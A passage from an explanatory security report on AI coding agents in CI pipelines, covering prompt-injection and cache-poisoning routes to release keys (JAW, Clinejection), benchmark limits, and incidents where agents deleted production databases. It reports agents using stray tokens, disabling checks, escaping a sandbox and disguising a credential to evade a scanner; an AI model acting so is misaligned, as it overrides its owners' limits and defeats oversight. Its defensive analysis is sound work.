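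4. A language model writes hostile text for a chain of permitted commands. JAW runs the workflow, notes how far the agent got and has the text revised.

The paper's example is a workflow from the repository of Google's Gemini CLI Action. The workflow labelled the outsider's text as untrusted, Gemini CLI added safety rules, and the harness permitted only a short list of commands, including ones that print and search files. A request to print the environment would have broken the safety rules. A command could read its own environment, but Gemini CLI had removed the key from it. JAW's text looked like a bug report asking for routine diagnostics, and it led the agent to read the parent process's environment instead, using a permitted command.

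Fendley and colleagues report that Google fixed this flaw. If the fix was the additional warnings that Guan described to SecurityWeek, a model that ignored them would still have had access to the same commands.

The researchers tested JAW on nine combinations of a workflow and a model, with three trials of up to ten attempts each, and it succeeded on all nine. On average, JAW needed 1 to 2.3 attempts to get past the model and the warnings in the prompt, and 2.3 to 6 to get past the limits in the harness as well. The command lists therefore slowed the attack but did not stop it. A version of JAW that did not know the harness's limits failed on four of the nine combinations.

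All the models in this test date from 2025, so current models may well refuse more often. The limits in the harness, however, work the same way whichever model sends the request.

In a larger collection of 112,568 GitHub workflows, JAW identified 4,174 that an outsider could take over. The researchers ran workflows in private copies with invented secrets, so they did not steal credentials from live projects. In their attack model, the outsider may rely on a maintainer to start the agent without noticing the hostile text. Wang and colleagues exclude workflows with an effective caller check, which is one reason their 103 confirmed prompt-to-agent paths are not directly comparable with JAW's total.

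### The machine that hosts the agent

A team that buys an agent as a service depends on command checks and isolation that it can't inspect. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports what IBM Research found when it tested two proprietary systems in 2025. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's agreement.

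One of the systems was an assistant that located bugs and proposed fixes when a developer added a special label to a GitHub issue. The assistant's developers compiled an allowlist from the commands that agents used most often in benchmarks. They left out dangerous commands, such as the one that deletes files, and prohibited some options of the commands they allowed. But the list included `find`, which searches for files, and `sed`, which edits text. Both have lesser-known features that start other programs. The developers blocked one such feature of `find` but missed another.

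These features allowed an outsider to make the assistant run any program by filing an issue. The testers opened a connection from the assistant's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, to their own machine. From the container, they could reach the company's internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of the repositories using the assistant, so an attack through one project's issue could have exposed other projects' code.

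The company's monitoring did not flag the testers' activity because it came from a trusted internal service. The developers had assumed that infrastructure secure enough for their other applications would also be secure enough for the assistant. But ordinary applications perform a fixed set of functions, while the assistant ran commands that a stranger had influenced.

The other system was a platform where customers could build and publish their own agents. Customers were supposed to run code there, so its security depended on the container around that code. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote access, the model identified it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. A debugging page also let customers run code without involving the model, so the model's judgement could not serve as a safeguard.

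The testers found that the container did not limit outgoing connections and that it contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data also carried over from one container to the next, so one customer could have found files from another's earlier session.

GitHub's own runners don't carry data over from one run to the next, but teams that connect their own machines have to clear them between runs. Eykholt and colleagues had the assistant's source code and tested it in an isolated copy of the service, which made their work easier than a real attacker's. They believe a determined outsider could have learned much the same by experimenting with the public assistant, which explained in its comments why an attempted attack had failed.

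### Why simulated tests mislead

Most tests of prompt injection give the agent imitation tools instead of a real runner, and a test program returns prepared or invented results. This is safe and takes few resources, but the result of an attack on a pipeline often depends on a file or process that the imitation leaves out.

Isbarov and colleagues measured the difference with three benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu. They wrote ten attack tasks for pipelines. Six depended on things that exist only on a live runner, such as the token in the Git settings, two were attacks that a real sandbox or network rule blocks, and two were controls that a simulator can represent properly. The ten tasks, five models and two kinds of job gave 100 combinations. They kept the 69 that all three simulators could handle and for which they had a live result, and called each one an attack channel. In live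 runs, 14 of the 69 worked.

| Simulator | Real successes it missed | False alarms among the 55 failures | Agreement with live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The benchmark misses these attacks because its simulated shell returns nothing when a model follows the hostile text and tries to read the setting that contains the token. A real runner would return a working credential, but the benchmark records a failed attack, even though the model behaves in the same unsafe way in both cases.

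Conversely, a simulated command can cause a false alarm by printing a token that the real sandbox would have removed or by sending data over a connection that the real network would have refused.

The agreement figures are misleading because the two simulators with the higher score detected no attacks. In live runs, 55 of the 69 channels failed, so a program that always predicted failure would also have agreed with 79.7 per cent of the results.

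The miss rate of 71.4 per cent should not be taken as AgentDojo's general error rate, because the researchers chose more than half of the tasks for their dependence on details of a live runner. The 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from 45 to 88 per cent, because there were only 14 real successes. It may still be too narrow, since many of the channels share a task or a model and are not fully independent.

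Isbarov and colleagues stress that these benchmarks were not designed to represent CI runners, and that a simulator with a more realistic runner would come closer to the live results. Their own framework includes a local mode that rebuilds the prompt from the workflow file and sends it straight to the model. An attempt takes less than five seconds in this mode, compared with one or two minutes on GitHub. They use it to develop the wording of an attack, then confirm the result with a live run.

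A team can run a similar test on its own pipeline, using a private copy of the repository and worthless credentials. The copy needs the same checkout settings, sandbox and token permissions as the original, because a difference in any of them can change the result.

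## How a steered agent reaches later jobs and releases

Giving an agent's job few permissions is a common way to limit the harm a steered agent can do, but it does not protect a release if another job uses something the agent's job can write. The other job may hold the publishing key, and it usually has no way to detect whether a stranger influenced the files it uses. The makers of the coding agent Cline ran an issue-answering agent whose workflow token could only read the repository and write to issues. Any GitHub user could still have used that agent to reach the keys for publishing Cline.

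### Outputs, files and commits

The simplest thing one job can pass to another is a value. On the prompt-to-script path, the harm depends on how the later script uses the model's answer. A wrong label is a nuisance, but an answer that sets a version number or marks a change as safe to merge can affect a release. Wang and colleagues found that 371 of the 1,033 actions they examined make the model's answer available to later steps.

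Files are a second channel, because an agent that can write them can change a build script or an installed package that a later step of the same job will run. If that step has a deployment key, the agent's changes run with access to the key, even though the workflow never gave the agent that access.

Moving the later step to a separate job helps only if the new job starts from a clean copy of the code. Many workflows upload files as an artifact, which GitHub stores for other jobs to download, and a team's own runner may keep the whole folder between jobs. Novee's attack on OpenAI's repository relied on a writable AGENTS.md that persisted between stages in this way.

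An agent can affect later jobs through its commits, which other workflows build. A push with the workflow token doesn't start a new workflow, but the next scheduled build of the branch will include the commit. Some teams give the agent a different credential so that tests run on its changes, and its pushes then start workflows just as a person's would. An agent whose token can start workflows manually doesn't need a commit. GitHub's central rules can prevent this by allowing only maintainers to start workflows manually.

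Chains of workflows were dangerous before they included agents. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes an August 2024 incident in the Azure Karpenter Provider, a component of Microsoft's cloud software. A pull request started a chain in which a privileged workflow fetched and ran code from a stranger's fork, leaking the pipeline's credentials.

### How a shared cache carries files into a release

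A cache usually holds downloaded packages. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a workflow saves a folder under a key, and a later run requests that key. The key often contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that lists the project's dependencies, so when the list changes, the key changes and the project gets a new cache entry.

Cache poisoning means saving harmful files under a key that a more trusted job will use. The key contains a hash that covers the list of dependencies but not the cached files. In a public repository, anyone can work out which key the next build will request. The trusted job finds an entry under that key and restores it.

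Two of GitHub's rules make this harder. Under the first, a run can restore cache entries from its own branch and the default branch but not from a sibling branch, and an entry saved by a `pull_request` run is available only to that pull request. But a run triggered by an issue runs on the default branch, and every other run can restore that branch's cache.

The second rule is that nobody can change an existing entry, so an attacker has to remove the real entry before saving a false one under the same key. A repository has 10 GB of cache by default, and when the total exceeds that limit, GitHub evicts the entries that have gone unused for longest (GitHub, 2025). A job that saves more than 10 GB of junk can therefore push out the real entries and then reuse their keys.

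Accounts differ on how fast this works. Security researcher Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* says GitHub has evicted cache entries immediately since November 2025, so a single run can do everything within minutes. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) announced hourly rather than daily checks. In that case, an attacker might need a longer run or a second issue, but could still finish well before the next nightly release.

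Restricting the workflow token doesn't restrict access to the cache. GitHub explains in a proposal for new cache controls that every run automatically receives a cache credential, regardless of the workflow's `permissions` block.

### Clinejection

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 answered new issues. They let any GitHub user start the agent, which had a general shell and tools for editing files and reading the web. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt. The job held an Anthropic API key but none of Cline's publishing keys.

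Khan found the flaw later that month. He describes a route from an issue to the publishing keys:

1. An outsider opens an issue whose title presents the installation of a package as something Claude has to do before it can continue.
2. Claude installs the package from the outsider's fork. The installation itself runs the outsider's code, so Claude has no opportunity to inspect it first.
3. That code fills the cache until GitHub evicts Cline's real entries, then saves harmful files under the keys that the nightly release will request.
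4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly release restores these files. The outsider's code now runs in a job that has the publishing keys.

The model takes part only in the first two steps. A more cautious model could have refused to install the package but could not have stopped the code once it was running.

Cline's production release workflow did not use the cache and required a maintainer's approval, but the keys for nightly releases could also publish production versions. VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute Cline's editor extension, issue keys to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and production versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a key can be limited to one package, but the nightly and production versions of Cline's command-line program shared a package. Someone who stole the nightly keys could upload a production version directly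 to the registry, without starting the workflow that required approval.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried to reach Cline three more times and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, according to its own account of the incident, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

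The replacement failed for npm because the team deleted the wrong key. The team then checked npm's management page for the organization, which listed no active keys, but the exposed key still worked and did not appear there. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working keys for npm and OpenVSX. Khan forwarded the warning, and the next day Cline repeated that it had revoked every old key, though it had not found the one that still worked. Cline now compares the key's fingerprint and tests whether the key itself has stopped working.

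On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, someone used the remaining key to publish `cline@2.3.0`. It differed from the previous version only by an added installation script, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the right key.

Likhith (2026) reports in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the release after 14 minutes. A user account, not Cline's pipeline, had published it, and it lacked the usual signed record of the package's origin. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases had used identity federation, whereas Rizwan lists federation among the changes made after the incident. Both can be right if Cline already used federation but had left an old key active. Rizwan's statement that npm publishing now uses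 federation exclusively is consistent with this. Adopting federation does little for security until the team deletes the key it was meant to replace.

### What is known about the theft

Khan tested the hostile issue title on a copy of Cline's repository, with his own API key. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes his later statement that he did not conduct overt tests on Cline's repository. For the cache, he relied on Cline's workflow files and on his experience with the same technique in other projects.

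Rizwan confirms that the agent's job and the nightly release shared a cache, and accepts that the whole route was open. But he describes what an attacker "could" do and doesn't say that anyone did it.

Some evidence suggests that someone tried this attack. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly releases failed without any output during the checkout action's cleanup step. Cacheract, Khan's public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning, changes the code of that step and causes the same silent failure when the change goes wrong. Khan concludes that someone apparently poisoned the cache, and considers the issue agent the most obvious way in, though he is not certain. The failures came before his disclosure, so his article probably did not give the intruder the idea.

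Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the npm release to exploitation of the flaw Khan had found. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed, which fits the evidence better. Khan's route is still the most likely explanation, because it led to the key that someone later used, and the suspicious failures occurred in the workflows that held that key.

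| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A hostile title makes Claude run a stranger's code | Khan demonstrated it on a copy |
| The agent's job could write to the nightly release's cache | Rizwan confirms it |
| Someone poisoned Cline's cache | Khan infers it from the failed cleanup steps |
| The intruder got in by opening an issue | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| The intruder stole the npm key through the cache | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
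| Someone published `cline@2.3.0` with a valid npm key | Rizwan confirms it |

The number of people affected is also uncertain. Likhith's figure of about 4,000 is a count of downloads rather than installations. Automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and one machine may download the same package several times. The AI Incident Database cites around 90,000 weekly downloads of Cline's package, or about 4,300 in eight hours, so the count for 2.3.0 looks like the package's ordinary traffic. Some machines did install OpenClaw, since Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in its installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

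OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) gives the incident a low severity rating, and Rizwan calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign. Likhith disagrees because OpenClaw is designed to run with broad access to a machine. Cline compared the releases published between 21 December and 17 February with its source code and release records, and found no other unauthorized version. The harm was small mainly because of what the intruder chose to publish, since the same key could have been used to publish a version that stole passwords.

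### Cache poisoning after Cline

A clearer case of a poisoned cache reaching a release followed in May 2026, when an attacker targeted TanStack, a set of widely used libraries for web applications. The attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The published accounts don't mention an AI agent.

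SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* describes how the attacker reached TanStack's release pipeline. A pull request from a fork started a `pull_request_target` workflow, which ran the attacker's code and saved poisoned packages in the shared cache. The release pipeline later restored them.

Accounts differ on which credential the attacker then used. SafeDep describes a stolen GitHub token, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321* reports that the attacker took the release job's identity statement from the runner's memory and published through TanStack's own federated login. If Tenable is right, federated login did not help because the attacker's code was running inside the job that npm was configured to trust. Monitoring for releases from outside the pipeline, which caught `cline@2.3.0`, would also have been less likely to catch this attack.

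In June 2026 GitHub limited cache writes, which closes Khan's route for an agent that starts when someone opens an issue. But GitHub states that runs started by a push to the default branch, by a schedule or by hand can still write to that branch's cache. An agent scheduled to work through the day's issues every night reads the same text from strangers and can still write to the cache.

GitHub has also proposed a setting that would let a workflow give up write access to the cache, or all access to it. The cache service would enforce the setting, so a steered agent could not override it. Existing workflows would keep write access unless their maintainers changed them. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that a nightly build with write access could still poison a release that restores the cache.

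### The agent's reach in a three-job pipeline

These cases suggest that an agent's effective reach generally includes every job that trusts something the agent can write. To find these jobs, a team can start a list with the agent's own job, add each job that runs, restores or acts on something a listed job can write, and repeat until the list stops growing. The blast radius includes the credentials of every job on the list.

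Suppose a project has three jobs:

- `triage` runs every night. An agent with a shell reads the day's new issues and labels them. Its workflow token can read the code and write to issues.
- `build` runs an hour later on the main branch. It restores the project's dependencies from the cache and turns the code into a package. It has no secrets.
- `publish` downloads the finished package and uploads it to npm. It holds the only publishing key and never uses the cache.

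The `triage` job's own permissions let a steered agent mislabel issues, post bad comments and leak the key for its model. The agent can also write to the cache, because the job runs on a schedule. `build` restores files from that cache, so the agent can affect `build` and, through it, `publish`, which uploads the package that `build` has made. The agent can therefore reach the publishing key, although the key is two jobs away and `publish` reads neither the issues nor the cache.

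The next table shows how different changes to this pipeline affect the agent's reach.

| Change | Jobs within reach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | `build` restores files that `triage` can save |
| `publish` uses identity federation instead of a key | All three | `publish` still uploads whatever `build` has made |
| `build` stops using the cache | `triage` | No other job uses anything that `triage` can write |
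| `build` stops using the cache, but `triage` may push to main | All three | `build` compiles the agent's commits |
| `build` stops using the cache, but `publish` waits while any issue has the label "blocker" | `triage` and `publish` | The agent can delay or permit a release by changing labels |

An agent's reach can range from full control to a small influence. In the last case, an agent that can only change the label decides when a release goes out but can't alter its contents. A check can also put a job out of the agent's reach if it covers what the job relies on. If `build` compared every restored file with a trusted fingerprint, it would reject a poisoned cache entry. The hash in the cache key doesn't do this because it covers only the list of dependencies.

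Khan advises projects not to use caches in release builds, where he considers integrity more important than a few minutes of build time. Cline has removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Applying the same rule job by job would change nothing here, because `publish` has the key but no cache. The team would have to remove the cache from `build`, which has no secrets.

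## Damage without an attacker: mistakes and unrequested actions

An agent can destroy a production system while working on an honest request from the system's owner, without any hostile issue or poisoned cache. Several such cases became public in 2025 and 2026. Some of the people who lost data wrote detailed accounts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reported similar behaviour by agents their own employees were using.

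### Four kinds of failure

An agent's credentials determine what it can do, but what it is authorized to do depends on its owner's request. A request such as "fix the failing deployment" leaves most of the limits unstated, so the agent has to infer them, and it can go wrong in four ways.

| Failure | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the state of the system | Takes a reasonable step based on a wrong picture of what exists | It uses an old inventory as if it were the current one |
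| Misread scope | Applies a request or a command to more than the owner meant | Asked to tidy old branches, it also deletes those on the shared server |
| Use of a credential found along the way | Uses a key that someone left within reach for another purpose | Its own login fails, so it tries a token from an unrelated file |
| Action beyond its authority | Takes a step nobody requested in order to finish the task | A safety check blocks a deployment, so it skips the check |

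Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) distinguishes honest mistakes from overeager behaviour. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test resource. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve of.

This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Better information can prevent a false belief or a misread scope, but it may not stop an agent that knows a token belongs to another task and uses it anyway. Real incidents often combine several of the four failures.

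### The wrong inventory at DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Claude Code deleted the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club's online course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and rankings. Alexey Grigorev, who managed the platform, was at the keyboard, and he describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

The deletion happened through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. A team describes the servers, networks and databases it wants in configuration files, and Terraform records the resources it already manages in a state file. Before a change, Terraform compares the configuration with the state file and draws up a plan. If the configuration includes a database that the state file doesn't list, Terraform plans to create one. If someone tells Terraform to destroy everything, it deletes what the state file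 lists. An incorrect state file therefore leads Terraform to create or delete the wrong resources, even when the program itself works correctly.

Grigorev describes the following sequence:

1. He wanted to move a second website to AWS and added it to the Terraform setup that ran the course platform. Claude advised him to keep the two separate, but sharing would save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.
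2. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but some duplicates already existed.
3. He asked Claude to identify the duplicates with AWS's own command-line tool and delete only those.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the archived Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the current one. Grigorev didn't notice.
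5. Claude reported that it couldn't finish the job with the AWS tool. It proposed to have Terraform destroy the resources, since Terraform had created them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead.
6. Terraform deleted the platform's database, private network, server cluster and load balancers. The database's automated snapshots disappeared with it.

The same clean-up command would have had very different effects at different times that evening.

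| State file in use | What it listed | What the clean-up would have removed |
|---|---|---|
| None, at the start | Nothing | Nothing |
| The file from that evening's interrupted run | The duplicates | The duplicates |
| The file from the old computer | The course platform | The course platform |

The old file described the course platform well enough for Terraform to find and delete it. Claude wrongly believed that the state file listed only the duplicates. That had been true until Claude unpacked the archive, and its reason for using Terraform had been sound until then.

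Grigorev calls the incident his own fault, and he had the best chance to prevent it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, but according to his timeline, the command ran with automatic approval. The list would have included the production database. He had caught the earlier error because he saw an unexpectedly long list, but this time he saw only Claude's explanation, which sounded sensible.

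Claude could also have prevented the loss by listing the contents of the state file before using it for a deletion. It had unpacked the archive itself, so it had access to this information. Grigorev's account does not show whether Claude understood that it had replaced the file. AWS deletion protection, which Grigorev has since switched on, would have blocked the deletion of the database.

Grigorev moved to a more expensive AWS support plan to get a quick answer, and this added about 10 per cent to his cloud costs. While he waited, he knew the records of older courses might be gone permanently. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

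### The borrowed token at PocketOS

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database at Railway, a cloud hosting provider. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026) gives the PocketOS founder's account, and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026) gives Railway's.

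The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it hit a credential problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database's files. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data. The agent used it to delete the production volume, which also deleted the volume's backups. By Crane's account, this took nine seconds.

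The damage required three of the four failures to occur together. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to staging, used a token that Crane had made for another job, and took a destructive step that nobody had requested. If the volume had belonged only to staging, the company would have lost only some test data. Without the token, the agent could not have deleted anything at Railway.

Much of the attention went to the explanation the agent gave afterwards. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes it at length, including the agent's statement that it had guessed instead of checking. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A model asked to explain an earlier action generates new text from the session so far and the wording of the question, and that text may not match what caused the action.

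The explanation also cites a rule against destructive Git commands, but the rule as quoted did not cover the deletion, because the agent had sent a request to Railway's programming interface (API). Crane's broader conclusion, which does not depend on the confession, is that instructions in a prompt are only advice and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits.

Crane wrote before Railway had recovered the data, which explains part of the disagreement between the two accounts.

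| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every token had full power | Yes, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were on the same volume and went with it | They looked unavailable after the deletion, and Railway also keeps copies off site |
| Could Railway restore the data? | Railway had no answer after more than 30 hours | Yes, all of it |

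Both may be partly right about tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, but he does not describe one that can only manage domains, which is what Crane needed. A token limited to the right project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

According to Computing, Railway needed two days to recover the data. PocketOS worked from a three-month-old backup until then, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

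People could also delete data by mistake through Railway's API. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, a customer reported deleting the wrong production volume through the same kind of request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. The customer did not mention an agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only deletions in the web dashboard had a 48-hour recovery period.

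Railway extended that period to the API in the week of the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab writes that the API had handled the agent's request exactly as it would one from a CI pipeline.

### Replit and Kiro

An earlier case had already made this kind of failure widely known. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software platform Replit when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the production system. Fortune reported that month that the agent told Lemkin he could not restore the data, but that he then recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases.

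A disputed case at Amazon Web Services (AWS) came closer to unattended operation. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a customer-facing AWS system had failed for 13 hours the previous December. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment." Several employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

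Amazon rejected this account the next day. It attributed the outage to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false." It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes the company calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence."

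Amazon's explanation and the central claim about Kiro can both be true. A role with too much access explains why a tool could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon's statement does not address whether Kiro chose the deletion. A fixed script with the same role would have deleted the environment only if someone had written that step into it. But the account of Kiro's decision comes from anonymous sources, and outsiders can't check it without a log from the session.

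A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned outages of Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that this reference was removed before the meeting about them. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. Even if the original document was right, people deploying code they wrote with AI help is a different risk from an agent changing a live system itself.

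### Overreach in the developers' own records

Public accidents show the cases that went badly enough for someone to write about them. The companies that develop the models also see smaller ones. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and its post on auto mode gives several examples:

- A user asked an agent to clean up old branches. The agent compiled a list that included branches on the shared server and tried to delete them.
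- After an authentication error, an agent searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.
- A user asked an agent to cancel "my job." The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else, and tried to delete it.
- A check blocked a deployment, and the agent tried again with the check switched off.

The search for other tokens closely resembles what happened at PocketOS, which suggests that the PocketOS incident was not a freak accident. Anthropic's log also records one agent uploading an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and another trying to change the structure of a production database. In the post, Anthropic does not say how many sessions the log covers.

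OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test of a model that works on one task for hours or days. The model was looking for faster ways to train a small language model, a task with a public leaderboard. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the leaderboard's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the leaderboard's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened a public pull request.

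No attacker had written the leaderboard's instructions. They were ordinary guidance for contributors, like that in many repositories, and the model put them ahead of its user's explicit limit. OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up on the pull request. Persistence makes a model more useful on long tasks, but OpenAI had in practice been relying on models to give up.

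In another test, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential and carried on. It wrote in its comments that it was working around the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions before restoring limited access. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations with the new safeguards, they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. They missed only ones that the company judged minor, including an attempt to log in to other employees' machines without good reason.

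Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than with Opus 4.7, which is itself newer than the model PocketOS used. But Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goal, according to its system card. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that Mythos 5 is aware at the time that these actions are off limits. If so, clearer information about what is off limits would not have stopped them.

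OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points to independent tests in the same card that fit OpenAI's claim less well. In these simulations, Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then continued without human approval.

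### What carries over when nobody is watching

The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents happened in developer sessions, not CI runs. In both cases, someone had started the agent for their own work on infrastructure they managed. Any conclusion about pipelines is therefore an inference, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

Having a person present prevented only some of the damage. Grigorev stopped the first mistake but allowed the second, and the deletion at PocketOS took seconds. In an unattended pipeline, nobody would have been there to make the one intervention that worked. Terraform would have kept building a second copy of everything, and the team might not have found out until the bill arrived.

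An agent in a terminal can stop and ask its user. In a pipeline, its question ends up in a log or a comment, and the job finishes without an answer. Maintainers tired of unfinished runs may then tell the agent to solve problems by itself. This instruction encourages the behaviour that went wrong at PocketOS, where the agent met an obstacle and found its own way past it.

The mix-up over state files is less likely in a pipeline. A fresh runner has no state file of its own, so a team that runs Terraform there has to keep the file in shared storage. Grigorev has since moved his state file to shared storage too. But the shared file already lists the production system, so an agent that can run Terraform with that file and a sufficiently powerful cloud role could delete production by misreading the scope of one clean-up request.

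An agent on a fresh runner is less likely than one on a developer's laptop to come across a forgotten personal token like the one at PocketOS, because the runner doesn't contain years of the developer's files. It can still find the job's own credentials and any key committed to the repository. A team's own long-lived runner can also accumulate old files, as a laptop does.

The most serious difference may be the delay before anyone notices. Grigorev checked his site shortly after the deletion and immediately began looking for backups. If a nightly job deletes a database on Friday evening, the team may not find out until Monday, after a 48-hour recovery period has expired. By then the schedule may also have started the agent again, and it might try to repair the broken system. Abdelwahab says that agents tend to continue after a mistake where a person would stop and ask for help. He gives no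 data, and Railway sells its own agent, but OpenAI's experience with persistent models makes the claim plausible.

### Why no base rate exists

Nobody knows how often an agent with production access causes this kind of damage. Public databases collect failures, such as the DataTalks.Club case, which the AI Incident Database records as *Incident 1424* based on Grigorev's post and one news article. No database counts the runs in which an agent changed a live system and nothing went wrong, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

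The count of failures is also incomplete, because many companies would prefer not to disclose them, especially if they recovered the data. Grigorev and Crane chose to publish their stories, but the Kiro outage became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

The known cases give little indication of how often serious accidents happen. If each of the roughly 30,300 workflow files that referred to Claude Code Action in September 2026 ran once a day, they would produce about 11 million runs a year. Ten serious accidents a year would be about one per million runs, and a thousand would be about one per 11,000. The public record is compatible with either rate. Many of those workflows also have no access to production.

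Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for most of these 10 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol for some. The test did not measure how often agents do this in CI pipelines.

The agents' task was to attack simulated networks, and AISI had deliberately set permissive conditions. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the open internet. The resulting rate of about 8 per cent shows that serious overreach is possible when the limits are unclear, but it is not an estimate for agents that label issues or repair builds.

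A team can at least count the accidents in its own runs, along with near misses such as a blocked deletion or a search for other tokens. But 1,000 runs without an accident are still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.4 per cent, by the Wilson method that Isbarov and colleagues use. At 20 runs a day, that rate would mean about one accident every two weeks.

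## How the risks compare with those of an ordinary service account

Attackers have stolen keys from CI jobs that run fixed scripts, and have used such jobs to publish malicious packages. An AI agent has the same risks because it runs on the same machines with the same kinds of credentials. Any added risk depends on what the agent can do with those credentials that a script could not.

### What goes wrong without an agent

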